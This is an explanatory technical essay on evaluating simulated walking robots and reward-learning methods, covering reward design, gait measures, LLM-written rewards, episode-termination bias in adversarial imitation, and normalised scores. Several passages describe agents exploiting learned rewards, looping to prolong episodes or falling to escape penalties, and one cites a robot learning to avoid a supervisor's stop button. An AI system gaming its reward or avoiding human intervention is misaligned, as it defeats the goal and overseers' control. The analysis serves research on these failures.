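The scramble scores 40% higher than the upright run under the standard return, but half as much under the product. With the speed limit alone, the two would tie, so the height term determines which scores higher.

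However, the new ranking depends on numbers the designer picked. If the required height were 0.9 metres, both gaits would score 1,000. An upright robot that hopped on one leg at 4 metres per second would also score 1,000, since the formula still doesn't measure how the legs move.

It is also harder to tell from the score how the agent moved. A score of 500 could come from a fast scramble, or from a perfect run that ended in a fall halfway through. If the speed term falls linearly to zero at a standstill, an upright walk at 2 metres per second would also score 500. Readers can work out the distance from a HalfCheetah return to within a few per cent, but they can't recover the separate terms from a product unless the researcher reports each one.

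### Task terms and helper terms

People who build walking robots rarely use distance as the whole reward. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, splits the reward into a task part and a style part. The task part measures only how closely the robot follows commanded speeds and turning rates. The style part discourages bouncing, rocking, large torques and abrupt changes in action.

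Following a command is very different from maximising speed. In *Around the World* (2026), which trains a 270-gram four-legged robot, the largest reward term is

$$3\exp(-e^2/0.005),$$

where $e$ is the gap between the commanded and actual forward speed. An error of 0.1 metres per second in either direction cuts this term from 3 to about 0.4. The survival bonus is only 0.2 per step, and the robot loses reward when its feet slip or its joints stray from a reference pose.

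*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) makes a similar change to the Hopper reward itself. The forward reward rises until 1 metre per second and then falls at the same rate, so a robot moving at 3 metres per second earns −1 per step instead of 3. A separate term discourages gaits that bend the knee backwards. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) gives full reward within a band around the target speed, then multiplies it by terms for sideways drift and head rotation.

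Physical robots can also be damaged, so *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) penalises force on the feet to soften each landing. It also penalises contact between the ground and the thighs or calves, because earlier versions of the robot scraped their calves when walking backwards. The benchmark rewards for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah include no comparable penalties.

A style term can be part of the goal or only a training aid, and the final score should reflect which one it is. Lee and colleagues treat style terms as aids, so by their standard a fast but ungainly gait is a success. For locomotion, their task reward is distance or velocity, and they call everything else in the hand-built reward a "heuristic". They point out that rewarding a robot for walking like a human could prevent it from finding a faster gait that looks nothing like human walking.

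HEPO trains two policies side by side, one on the heuristic reward alone and the other on both the heuristic reward and the task reward. If the second policy falls behind the first on the task, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight. HEPO was tested on 29 simulated tasks with five training runs each, and scores were rescaled so that a random policy got 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward got 1. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating the heuristic policy. Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training on the heuristic reward alone.

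This last result is weak evidence that distance is a poor training signal. Twenty of the 29 tasks involve two-handed manipulation, where the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Distance gives feedback at every step, so it should be much easier to learn from. The more useful lesson for evaluation is that Lee and colleagues trained on several rewards but scored every policy on the task reward.

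### Measuring the gait itself

If the manner of movement is part of the goal, it needs its own measurement. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to follow steering commands while moving like people, and measured the two separately. To measure the likeness, they gave a simulated Unitree G1 the speed commands from eight recorded motions, such as a fast walk or a sidestep. They then compared its joint angles with those in the recording, after stretching the time axis slightly so that a small delay wouldn't count as a difference in posture. The average joint error was 0.055 radians, or about 3 degrees. A policy that was given the full recorded motion had an average error of about 2 degrees.

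They also trained a baseline policy for command-following and robustness without any human data. On the Atlas R1 robot, the baseline and the policy trained on human data followed speed commands about equally well over most of the range, and the baseline usually reached high speeds sooner. In snapshots of the walk, however, the baseline lacked the other policy's clear knee extension and heel-to-toe roll. This is good evidence that a speed measurement can miss a visible difference in gait. This gait comparison is only visual, though, because the joint errors cover only the policies trained on human data.

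Similarity to a recording is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a graceful gait that differs from the recording would count as an error. Zhang and colleagues use similarity as a proxy because they consider style subjective and hard to measure directly.

Other measures don't need a recording. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, used seven of them to compare trotting controllers on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot:

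| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Contact smoothness | how regular the foot touchdowns are |
| Joint jerk | how abruptly joint acceleration changes |
| Joint motion | how fast the joints turn on average |
| Stride frequency | steps per second |
| Cadence entropy | how irregular the time between strides is |
| Phase consistency | how stable the timing between diagonal legs is |
| Phase offset | how far diagonal legs are from moving together (ideally 0° in a trot) |

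Over seven or eight trials per controller, their policy had the most regular rhythm and the most stable timing between diagonal legs. The manufacturer's controller had a phase offset closer to the ideal of zero. So even for a trot, which has a fairly precise definition, the best controller depends on the measure. Researchers could compute most of these measures from motion recorded in a simulator, without further training.

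### Rewards written by language models

Sadikoglu and colleagues measured gait as part of a larger test of rewards written by language models. In their system, ROOT, a language model turns an instruction such as "Hop forward as fast as possible" into a reward function written as code, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on it. A second model processes videos of the result and generates a description of what went wrong. ROOT stores each attempt and uses the record to select which earlier reward to revise. The motivating example is a robot that is told to trot but drags its hind legs and pulls itself along with its front ones, which would still earn plenty of reward for forward motion.

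They compared ROOT with five other systems on seven tasks. Eureka and Text2Reward also have a language model write reward code, while LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded runs. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the main score was average forward velocity multiplied by average survival. For specific gaits, it was a percentage based on measurements such as the timing of foot contacts. Three video models also rated each policy from 1 to 5 on posture, style and coordination. These scores often disagreed:

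| Task | System | Score from simulator measurements | Video rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, run fast | Text2Reward | 7.08 | 4.11 |
| HalfCheetah, run fast | Eureka | 1.79 | 4.11 |
| HalfCheetah, run fast | ROOT | 6.99 | 4.33 |
| Ant, crawl sideways like a crab | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| Ant, crawl sideways like a crab | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
| Go2, trot | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Go2, trot | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |

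On HalfCheetah, where the instruction was to run as fast as possible, the video models gave the same rating to two policies, one of which was four times as fast as the other. Such ratings can't replace a measurement of speed. On the crab task, the ratings favoured ROOT although its foot contacts matched the target pattern less often. Human judges also preferred ROOT to the other systems, which suggests that foot contacts measure only part of what people look for in a crab-like crawl.

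LAPP's trot is harder to interpret. Its score of 0.0% is the product of survival, speed tracking, coordination and smoothness, so a complete failure on any one of them would reduce the score to zero. The robot may have failed to trot, or it may have moved its legs properly at the wrong speed. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that the video ratings alone can't establish correct coordination, and interpret the ratings alongside the other measures.

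Across seven tasks, ROOT's average video rating was 4.14, against 3.56 for the strongest alternative. People preferred its behaviour in 51 to 63% of comparisons on the three gaits they judged, which is a modest advantage. The reported spread comes from running each selected policy with three random seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the language model started the search again.

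### When distance is enough

The difficulty of scoring gaits is a fairly good argument for using distance. A simulator knows the exact position of every body part, and Irpan gives this as a reason why rewards are easier to write for these tasks. Two laboratories with the same environment and the same policy should get the same distance, up to random variation, and neither has to pay human judges or choose a video model. A researcher also can't improve a result by choosing a more flattering definition of distance as easily as by choosing among seven gait measures.

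Distance is also the fairer test for some claims. Suppose a method learns from synthetic preferences, which come from the benchmark's reward formula. If two HalfCheetah clips show the same speed and effort, the formula rates them equally, even if one robot is on its back. It would be unreasonable to mark the method down for not learning which way up the robot should be, because the labels don't contain that information. If the claim is only that the method recovered the effects of a hidden formula, the return under that formula is the right score, with any survival bonus separated out.

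A distance score alone can't show that a method learned what people want. A person comparing the same two clips would probably prefer the robot on its feet, so the labels would contain information about posture that a distance score omits. A method that learned this preference could then get the same return as one that missed it.

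## Finding what episode endings give away

A method that learns from demonstrations or preferences is supposed to get all its information about the goal from that data. On Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, it also gets some from the environment, because the episode ends when the robot falls. Somebody who knew the task wrote the termination condition, which marks certain postures as failures. Episodes still end this way when the benchmark reward is hidden, and that alone can be enough to teach a robot to stay on its feet. HalfCheetah has no termination condition, so it doesn't have this problem.

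### How an ending can stand in for a reward

Learning algorithms count all reward after a termination as zero, so whether ending an episode benefits the robot depends on the reward it would have received by continuing. If the learned reward is positive at every step, a robot that falls loses all the reward it could still have collected, whereas if the reward is negative at every step, falling lets the robot avoid further penalties. Both effects occur even if the learned reward has nothing to do with the task.

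Suppose a reward-learning method produces a bad reward for Hopper. The reward is 0.6 per step for standing, 0.9 for toppling forward and 0.7 for lying on the ground, so both failures score higher than standing. One policy stands for 1,000 steps, and another topples and hits the ground after 60. The table gives each policy's undiscounted return under this reward and under the same reward minus 1 per step.

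| Setting | Stands | Falls after 60 steps | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at the fall | 600 | 54 | standing |
| Episode always lasts 1,000 steps | 600 | 712 | falling |
| Ends at the fall, 1 subtracted per step | −400 | −6 | falling |
| Always 1,000 steps, 1 subtracted per step | −400 | −288 | falling |

In the first row the robot learns to stand even though its reward is higher for lying down. It would score about 1,000 points on the benchmark, and nothing in that number would reveal the mistake. With a fixed episode length, the robot lies down and the mistake shows up. (Discounting narrows the gap in the first row but doesn't close it. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth 60 and falling about 41.)

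The last two rows show a second problem. With a fixed episode length, subtracting 1 per step lowers both policies' returns by 1,000, so their ranking doesn't change. When falls end the episode, the same subtraction reverses the ranking.

In preference learning, the labels often can't determine what constant to add to the reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues predict a person's choice from the difference between two clips' total rewards. If the clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally, so the prediction stays the same. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to average zero, which is harmless when every episode has the same length. But when falls end episodes, an arbitrary choice like this could determine whether the robot learns to stand or to fall.

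### The sign of the reward in adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, a classifier outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator. Researchers have several formulas for turning $D$ into a reward:

| Reward | Sign | At $D=0.1$ | At $D=0.5$ | At $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | never negative | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
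| $\log D$ | never positive | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rise with $D$, so they rank any two steps the same way, by which looks more like the demonstrator's. But they create different incentives to end an episode, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The first formula acts as a survival bonus, while the second penalizes the robot for every step it stays alive. The third can do either, but it is mostly negative early in training, because the classifier can easily tell an untrained policy from an expert. Robots trained on it therefore often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

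Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first formula by itself. They gave Hopper an untrained classifier that output 0.5 at every step, so the reward was a constant 0.69. With no demonstrations, the robot reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. A Hopper that stands motionless for a full episode earns the same return. This doesn't prove that the robot stood still, but it received no extra reward for travelling.

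This robot also outscored behavioural cloning, even though cloning had demonstrations to learn from. But cloning was easy to beat here because the demonstrations kept only every twentieth step, a common way of making imitation harder. Kostrikov and colleagues note that with complete demonstrations, cloning is competitive with GAIL, the original adversarial method of Ho and Ermon.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, gives the clearest evidence that the sign matters. Wang trained GAIL with eight reward formulas, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, five demonstrations and five training runs per setting. The normalised scores for six of the formulas were:

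| Reward | Range | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0 and up | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| $D$ | 0 to 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| $e^D$ | 1 to 2.7 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | any | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| $\log D$ | 0 and down | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| $-1/D$ | −1 and down | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

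The choice of formula makes almost no difference on HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, but on the other three robots it determines whether performance is expert-level or random. If the classifiers had simply learned bad rewards under some formulas, performance on HalfCheetah should have dropped too.

Positive rewards don't always work, as the row for $e^D$ shows. This formula is close to a rescaled version of $D$ with 1 added at every step. The extra constant does no harm on HalfCheetah, but on Ant it lowers the score from 1.11 to −0.01. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the demonstrator's damages early training. A bonus for staying alive can evidently be large enough to outweigh the informative part of the reward. An oversized survival bonus similarly left Reda and colleagues' walker balancing on the spot.

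The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot from a different simulator, the difference formula did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, while $\log D$ failed with both.

### When staying alive is the wrong thing to learn

A built-in survival bonus does harm on a task that the agent should finish. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this in an environment with only a start, a midpoint and a goal state. The demonstrator goes from start to midpoint to goal, and the episode ends. A second policy reaches the midpoint, steps back to the start, and then follows the demonstrator's route.

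A perfectly trained classifier bases $D$ on how often the demonstrator and the looping policy make each move. The move from start to midpoint makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and half of the policy's, so $D = 1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's moves but only a quarter of the policy's, so $D = 2/3$. The demonstrator never steps back, so $D = 0$ for that move.

With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the three moves earn about 0.301, 0.477 and 0. (These values use base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms make them all 2.3 times as large, which doesn't affect the comparison.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

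$$\begin{aligned}\text{demonstrator: }& 0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 = 0.773,\\ \text{loop: }& 0.301 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.301 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 = 1.059.\end{aligned}$$

The loop earns 37% more reward than the behaviour it is supposed to imitate. The direct route would earn more than the loop only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last move, and here it is 63%.

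Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) generalise the argument in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They imagine a perfect classifier that gives a reward of $R$ for each of the demonstrator's actions and nothing for any other. An agent one move from the goal gets $R$ once if it finishes. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong move and a right one, it gets $R$ every second step, for a discounted total of $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$. This total is more than $R$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.618, and is about $50R$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

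Positive rewards make the agent prolong the episode, a problem called survival bias. The opposite problem, termination bias, occurs when negative rewards make the agent end the episode any way it can.

On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, survival bias pushes the robot towards the right behaviour, so a test on these robots can't show the harm the bias does elsewhere. The walking results therefore don't support Wang's conclusion that survival bias may be less common than people had thought.

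The problem still comes up in current work on robot arms. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents with positive rewards that never complete a manipulation task, because completing it would end the episode and stop the rewards. For one imitation algorithm, the paper fixes this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every step, so that the reward is always negative. This is reasonable if success is the only way for an episode to end, but the same shift would encourage a walker to fall over, because falling ends its episode.

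### Learning a reward for the time after the end

Both biases arise because the algorithm assigns zero reward after a termination. In the usual mathematical description, the agent then enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where it earns no reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns a reward for this state instead.

DAC appends the absorbing state to every demonstration and every practice run that terminates. An extra number in the observation is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, and all the other numbers are 0 there. The classifier can then judge, as with any other state, whether being there is typical of the demonstrator. If the learned reward in the absorbing state is $r_{\text{end}}$, the return from the last step onwards becomes

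$$r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{end}}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 99. Suppose the demonstrator never falls, so the absorbing state appears only in the robot's own runs, and $D$ there is 0.1. Under the difference formula, a fall then loses the robot about 218 points (99 × 2.2), so falling is no longer a way to escape negative rewards. If every demonstration instead ends at a goal, the absorbing state looks like the demonstrator's, and finishing becomes worthwhile. The same algorithm handles both kinds of task without anyone choosing the sign of the reward.

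The large multiplier may also explain why Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the absorbing state's value directly from this formula was much less stable than letting it build up through ordinary learning updates. *RAPID* (2025), a study of drone navigation, reports that the gradual updates are unstable too when many episodes end at a goal or in a collision.

The clearest test of the repair used a simulated Kuka robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in another it had to push two blocks together. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no repair, the arm failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues also report that on tasks with a survival bonus, the difference formula gave worse policies and less stable training when the value after termination stayed at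 zero.

DAC's results on the standard robots are harder to attribute to the repair. DAC beat GAIL on all of them within a million steps, but it also switched to TD3, which needs far fewer steps because it reuses old experience. Measuring how much each change contributed would require testing them separately.

With DAC, the robot still discovers which postures end an episode, because the environment ends the episode when the robot reaches one. But the demonstrations now determine whether ending is good or bad, whereas previously the sign of the reward formula did.

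### Rewards that take both signs

Jena and colleagues wanted a simpler solution that doesn't modify the environment. They proposed using the difference formula by itself and called it a neutral reward. In their idealised argument, a perfect classifier gives a reward of $R$ for the demonstrator's action and $-R$ for any other. An agent one move from the goal can finish and receive $R$, or begin a loop worth $-R/(1+\gamma)$ in total, so finishing is always better. Ending the episode any other way gives $-R$ at the last step, which is also worse than finishing.

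They tested the idea on small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the only way to end the episode early is to reach the goal. The other three have wrong endings as well. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, although only the red one counts. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent hasn't opened the red one first. DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table shows success rates over three training runs with 20 episodes each:

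| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| constant $\log 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The formula $-\log(1-D)$ reached expert level on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but failed on almost all of the tasks here. The third row is the counterpart of the untrained classifier on Hopper. An agent trained with a constant penalty and no demonstrations solves Empty every time and crosses the lava room in 65% of attempts.

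DAC may have done worse because it uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending, so the state after stepping in lava looks the same as the state after reaching the goal. But Jena and colleagues ran their own version of DAC, which did not reuse old experience, so these results may understate how well the original performs.

Neutral rewards had the highest success rates in this test but scored about zero on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in Wang's PPO runs. This is probably because the argument assumes a perfect classifier, whose rewards are evenly balanced between positive and negative, while a real classifier gives an untrained policy negative rewards nearly all the time. A Hopper can escape those rewards by falling over, which takes well under a second and no skill. In a grid world, reaching an ending usually takes several correct moves, so the agent has more time to find steps that earn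 positive rewards. DAC's published algorithm also uses the difference formula, but with a learned reward for the absorbing state, and it does well on the walking robots. So a reward that takes both signs isn't enough to make endings neutral if the value after a fall is still fixed at zero.

### A small test for the bias

These biases are hard to isolate in simulated walking tasks because many other things affect the score. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tiny diagnostic tasks that each test for one possible flaw. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, adapt Kostrikov and colleagues' example. The agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode immediately.

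An unbiased imitation method should do well on both EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, since the demonstrations show what to do in each. Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three are called GAIL, so readers of a paper that reports "GAIL" results on Hopper can't tell from the name alone which bias the method had.

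They also tested an implementation of the preference method, with labels computed from the benchmark reward. Its results on both tasks were erratic, with expert performance in some runs and random performance in others. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. Every step has the same reward in these tasks, so every clip had the same total and the labels contained no information. As in the Hopper example, the comparisons left a constant in the reward undetermined, but here that constant was the whole reward. The reward network kept its random starting values throughout training, and those sometimes produced the right behaviour by luck.

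### Closing the leak

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, includes the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". There are several ways to avoid such environments.

Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments. They replaced each termination condition with a penalty in the benchmark reward for leaving the allowed range, for example by falling. The robot doesn't receive any of the benchmark reward, including this penalty, so it has to learn from the labels that falling is bad. Those labels come either from a synthetic judge, whose formula now includes the penalty, or from a person who watches the clips and prefers the robot that stays up. In Atari games, they similarly stopped signalling the loss of a life to the agent and covered the part of the screen that shows the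 score.

The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a ready-made alternative, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications (seals). Besides the diagnostic tasks, seals contains altered versions of the standard MuJoCo robot environments. These have fixed-length episodes, and their observations include everything needed to compute the benchmark reward.

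The second change addresses missing information in the observations. By default, they leave out position along the track, and the forward velocity they include is a close but inexact guide to the forward reward. A method could therefore fail because of the missing information and not because of a flaw in the method. With both changes, the environment no longer reveals part of the reward, and the observations include what a method needs to learn it.

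A lighter remedy is to keep the early stop but treat it as a truncation, so that the algorithm still estimates the reward that would have followed. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies this to robots whose human supervisor can press a stop button. When a press counted as a termination, the robot learned to avoid interventions even with the reward for them fixed at zero, because stopping prevented it from earning any more reward. Its success rate at the actual task collapsed.

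On a walker, this would remove the automatic zero after a fall. But the robot would have no experience of lying on the ground, so the estimate of what comes next would be largely a guess. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem because they continue after a fall, which gives the robot that experience.

### What learners lose without endings

Early endings exist because they make learning easier. Without them, a robot that fell in the first second of an 8-second episode would spend the other 7 seconds producing data about lying on the floor.

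Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, give a mathematical version of this for a simplified case, with a finite number of states and no randomness. They compare the reward that learners lose while they are still finding the best policy. In the worst case, a learner without early endings loses at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

times as much as a suitable learner with them, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number that count as failures. If 900 of 1,000 states are failures, the ratio is about 10. A walking robot has infinitely many possible states, so the formula gives an intuition and not a prediction.

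They also ran the experiment on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, training TD3 and a version of it with a memory of recent steps, each with and without early termination. They left the survival bonus out of training because every policy would collect all of it without early termination. Both algorithms learned to move with early termination, but neither learned on any of the three robots without it.

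The agents in this experiment received the forward reward. TD3 can fail on a fixed-length Hopper even with the correct reward, so when a reward-learning method fails there, the learned reward may not be the cause. Training the same algorithm on the benchmark reward in the same environment would test this. If that fails too, we can conclude little about reward learning from the result.

The experiment doesn't rule out learning to walk without endings. Both algorithms were variants of TD3, and the reward didn't directly encourage being upright. Christiano and colleagues' robots learned in fixed-length episodes, but with a different algorithm and a penalty for leaving the allowed range. The DeepMind Control Suite also doesn't end episodes when a robot falls, but its Walker and Hopper tasks reward height. It seems likely that a robot needs some signal about posture early in training, and that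 either an ending or a reward term can provide it.

Sun and colleagues' TD3 learned a basic walk without a survival bonus, which fits poorly with the earlier evidence. Reda and colleagues found that TD3 struggled to do this, even though falls ended the episode. The simulators differ, and Sun and colleagues' algorithm can subtract a penalty at termination, which might have the same effect as the bonus.

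### When a fall signal is legitimate

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule that can end an episode. A rule is loose if the best policy would never break it anyway, and tight if it changes which policy is best. Lava between the agent and its goal is a tight constraint, because the shortest path would otherwise go straight through it. They count the fall rules for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid as loose, since falling doesn't help a robot run as far as possible.

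A termination condition that suits one goal can prevent another. Hopper's tilt limit does not hinder a robot learning to run, but it would have cut short every backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught their Hopper. Keeping a termination condition therefore means assuming something about the goal, even if the condition looks like a neutral part of the simulator.

That assumption is often reasonable. Someone training a real robot usually knows that falls break it, and will stop the trial and pick the robot up whatever the learning algorithm does. Ignoring this knowledge would waste hardware for no benefit. If the aim is a robot that walks, the designer can supply the rule about falling and have the robot learn the rest from demonstrations or preferences.

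It is much less reasonable when the claim is about what the method inferred. If episodes end at every fall, a paper that says its robot learned the goal from 700 comparisons has left out another source of information, the episode endings. With an always-positive reward, the robot might have learned to stay up without any comparisons.

Endings can also make a comparison between methods unfair, even when every method runs in the same environment. Behavioural cloning trains only on recordings, so it gains nothing from the termination condition. GAIL with a positive reward strongly favours staying upright from the first episode. If GAIL beats cloning by a wide margin on Hopper, some of that margin may come from the termination condition. A similar margin on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, would be better evidence that the imitation method is responsible.

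## Judging imitation from demonstrations

Researchers who study imitation learning usually run the same experiment. They train an agent, called the expert, on the benchmark reward and record a few of its episodes. They then hide the reward and train an imitator on the recordings. They score the imitator with the benchmark reward and report its return relative to the expert's.

### Why return is an indirect measure

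An imitator is supposed to do what the expert does, whether or not that earns reward. Ho and Ermon express this aim with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

A policy's expected discounted return under a reward function $r$ is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The gap between the imitator and the expert is therefore

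$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

If the imitator's and the expert's occupancy measures match, the gap between their expected returns is zero for every reward function, including the hidden one. The gap can also be zero for one particular reward function when their behaviour is very different. For example, a HalfCheetah on its back can get the same return as the expert if it matches the expert's speed and effort.

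A much lower return than the expert's is therefore good evidence that the imitation failed, while an equal return only rules out some kinds of failure. A higher return than the expert's is also a mismatch, although results tables usually present it as a win. (Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, do aim to beat the demonstrator, so comparing them with GAIL on return favours their goal over GAIL's.)

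Researchers can measure the match more directly, for example by comparing the imitator's torques with the expert's in states from expert episodes that the imitator hasn't trained on. This measure, called action error, takes little compute, but it covers only the states the expert visits, so it misses compounding errors.

Another option is to compare the states that the two policies visit. The Wasserstein distance treats each set of states as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The result depends on how the distance between two states is measured. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the ordinary numerical distance can mislead, because a state can be numerically close to one of the expert's even if the robot can't get from one to the other. For example, a Hopper that has tilted just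 too far to recover has almost the same joint angles as one that can still recover.

Gait statistics, such as speed, joint range and the timing of foot contacts, are easier to interpret. But they cover only the features someone chose to measure, so they work best alongside the other two.

### Normalised scores

To put different robots on one scale, most papers report

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

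where $R$ is the imitator's average return. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

Normalising scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1 doesn't remove the survival bonus. Suppose a random policy scores 100 on Humanoid and the expert scores 6,000. An imitator that stands still for the whole episode earns about 5,000, so its normalised score is 4,900 / 5,900, or 0.83. From that score, a reader could mistake the motionless imitator for a slightly imperfect copy of the expert.

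The table gives a motionless robot's score under two sets of reference values, one from Ho and Ermon's paper and the other from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a much larger study by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). The calculation ignores effort and assumes that the robot stays up for 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Motionless return | Expert return, Ho and Ermon | Motionless score | Expert return, Orsini and colleagues | Motionless score |
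|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,463 | 0.06 | 8,770 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,571 | 0.28 | 2,798 | 0.35 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 6,717 | 0.15 | 4,118 | 0.24 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 4,228 | 0.25 | 5,637 | 0.19 |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 9,575 | 0.52 | 9,115 | 0.54 |

A motionless Humanoid's normalised score falls as the expert gets stronger, but even when the expert's return is above 9,000, it still scores more than half as much as the expert. Normalising the distance travelled instead of the return would give it a score near zero.

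The table also shows that "expert-level" has no fixed meaning. The HalfCheetah expert in Ho and Ermon's paper would score 0.52 on the other paper's scale, and their Walker2d expert would score 1.63. Normalised scores are hard to compare across papers unless both papers report the two reference returns.

### How GAIL beat behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon trained their experts with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two older imitation methods on nine control tasks, including those with the five standard robots.

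Ho and Ermon thinned each demonstration to about 50 pairs of states and actions. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied the procedure, describe it as keeping every twentieth step of an episode from a random starting point. Ho and Ermon used between 4 and 25 demonstrations per robot, except for Humanoid, which had between 80 and 240. Cloning held back 30% of the pairs to decide when to stop training, so with four demonstrations it had to learn to run from about 140 pairs.

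GAIL had the same recordings but could also practise. It ran for 25 million steps on most of the robots and 75 million on Humanoid. Converted to normalised scores, the results were:

| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
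| Walker2d | 25 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 0.59 | 1.08 |

GAIL's advantage with few demonstrations looks real. It is large on HalfCheetah, where neither episode endings nor a survival bonus can explain it. On three of the other four robots, it shrinks considerably with more demonstrations.

Walker2d is the exception, and cloning's results there are erratic. Cloning scored 0.89 with 11 demonstrations but only 0.19 with 18 and 0.24 with 25. More data shouldn't make a method that much worse, so the difference probably comes largely from luck in training. The averages for the running robots cover 50 episodes, but Ho and Ermon repeated the training only on four smaller tasks. The reported spreads therefore don't show how much a second training run would have changed the result.

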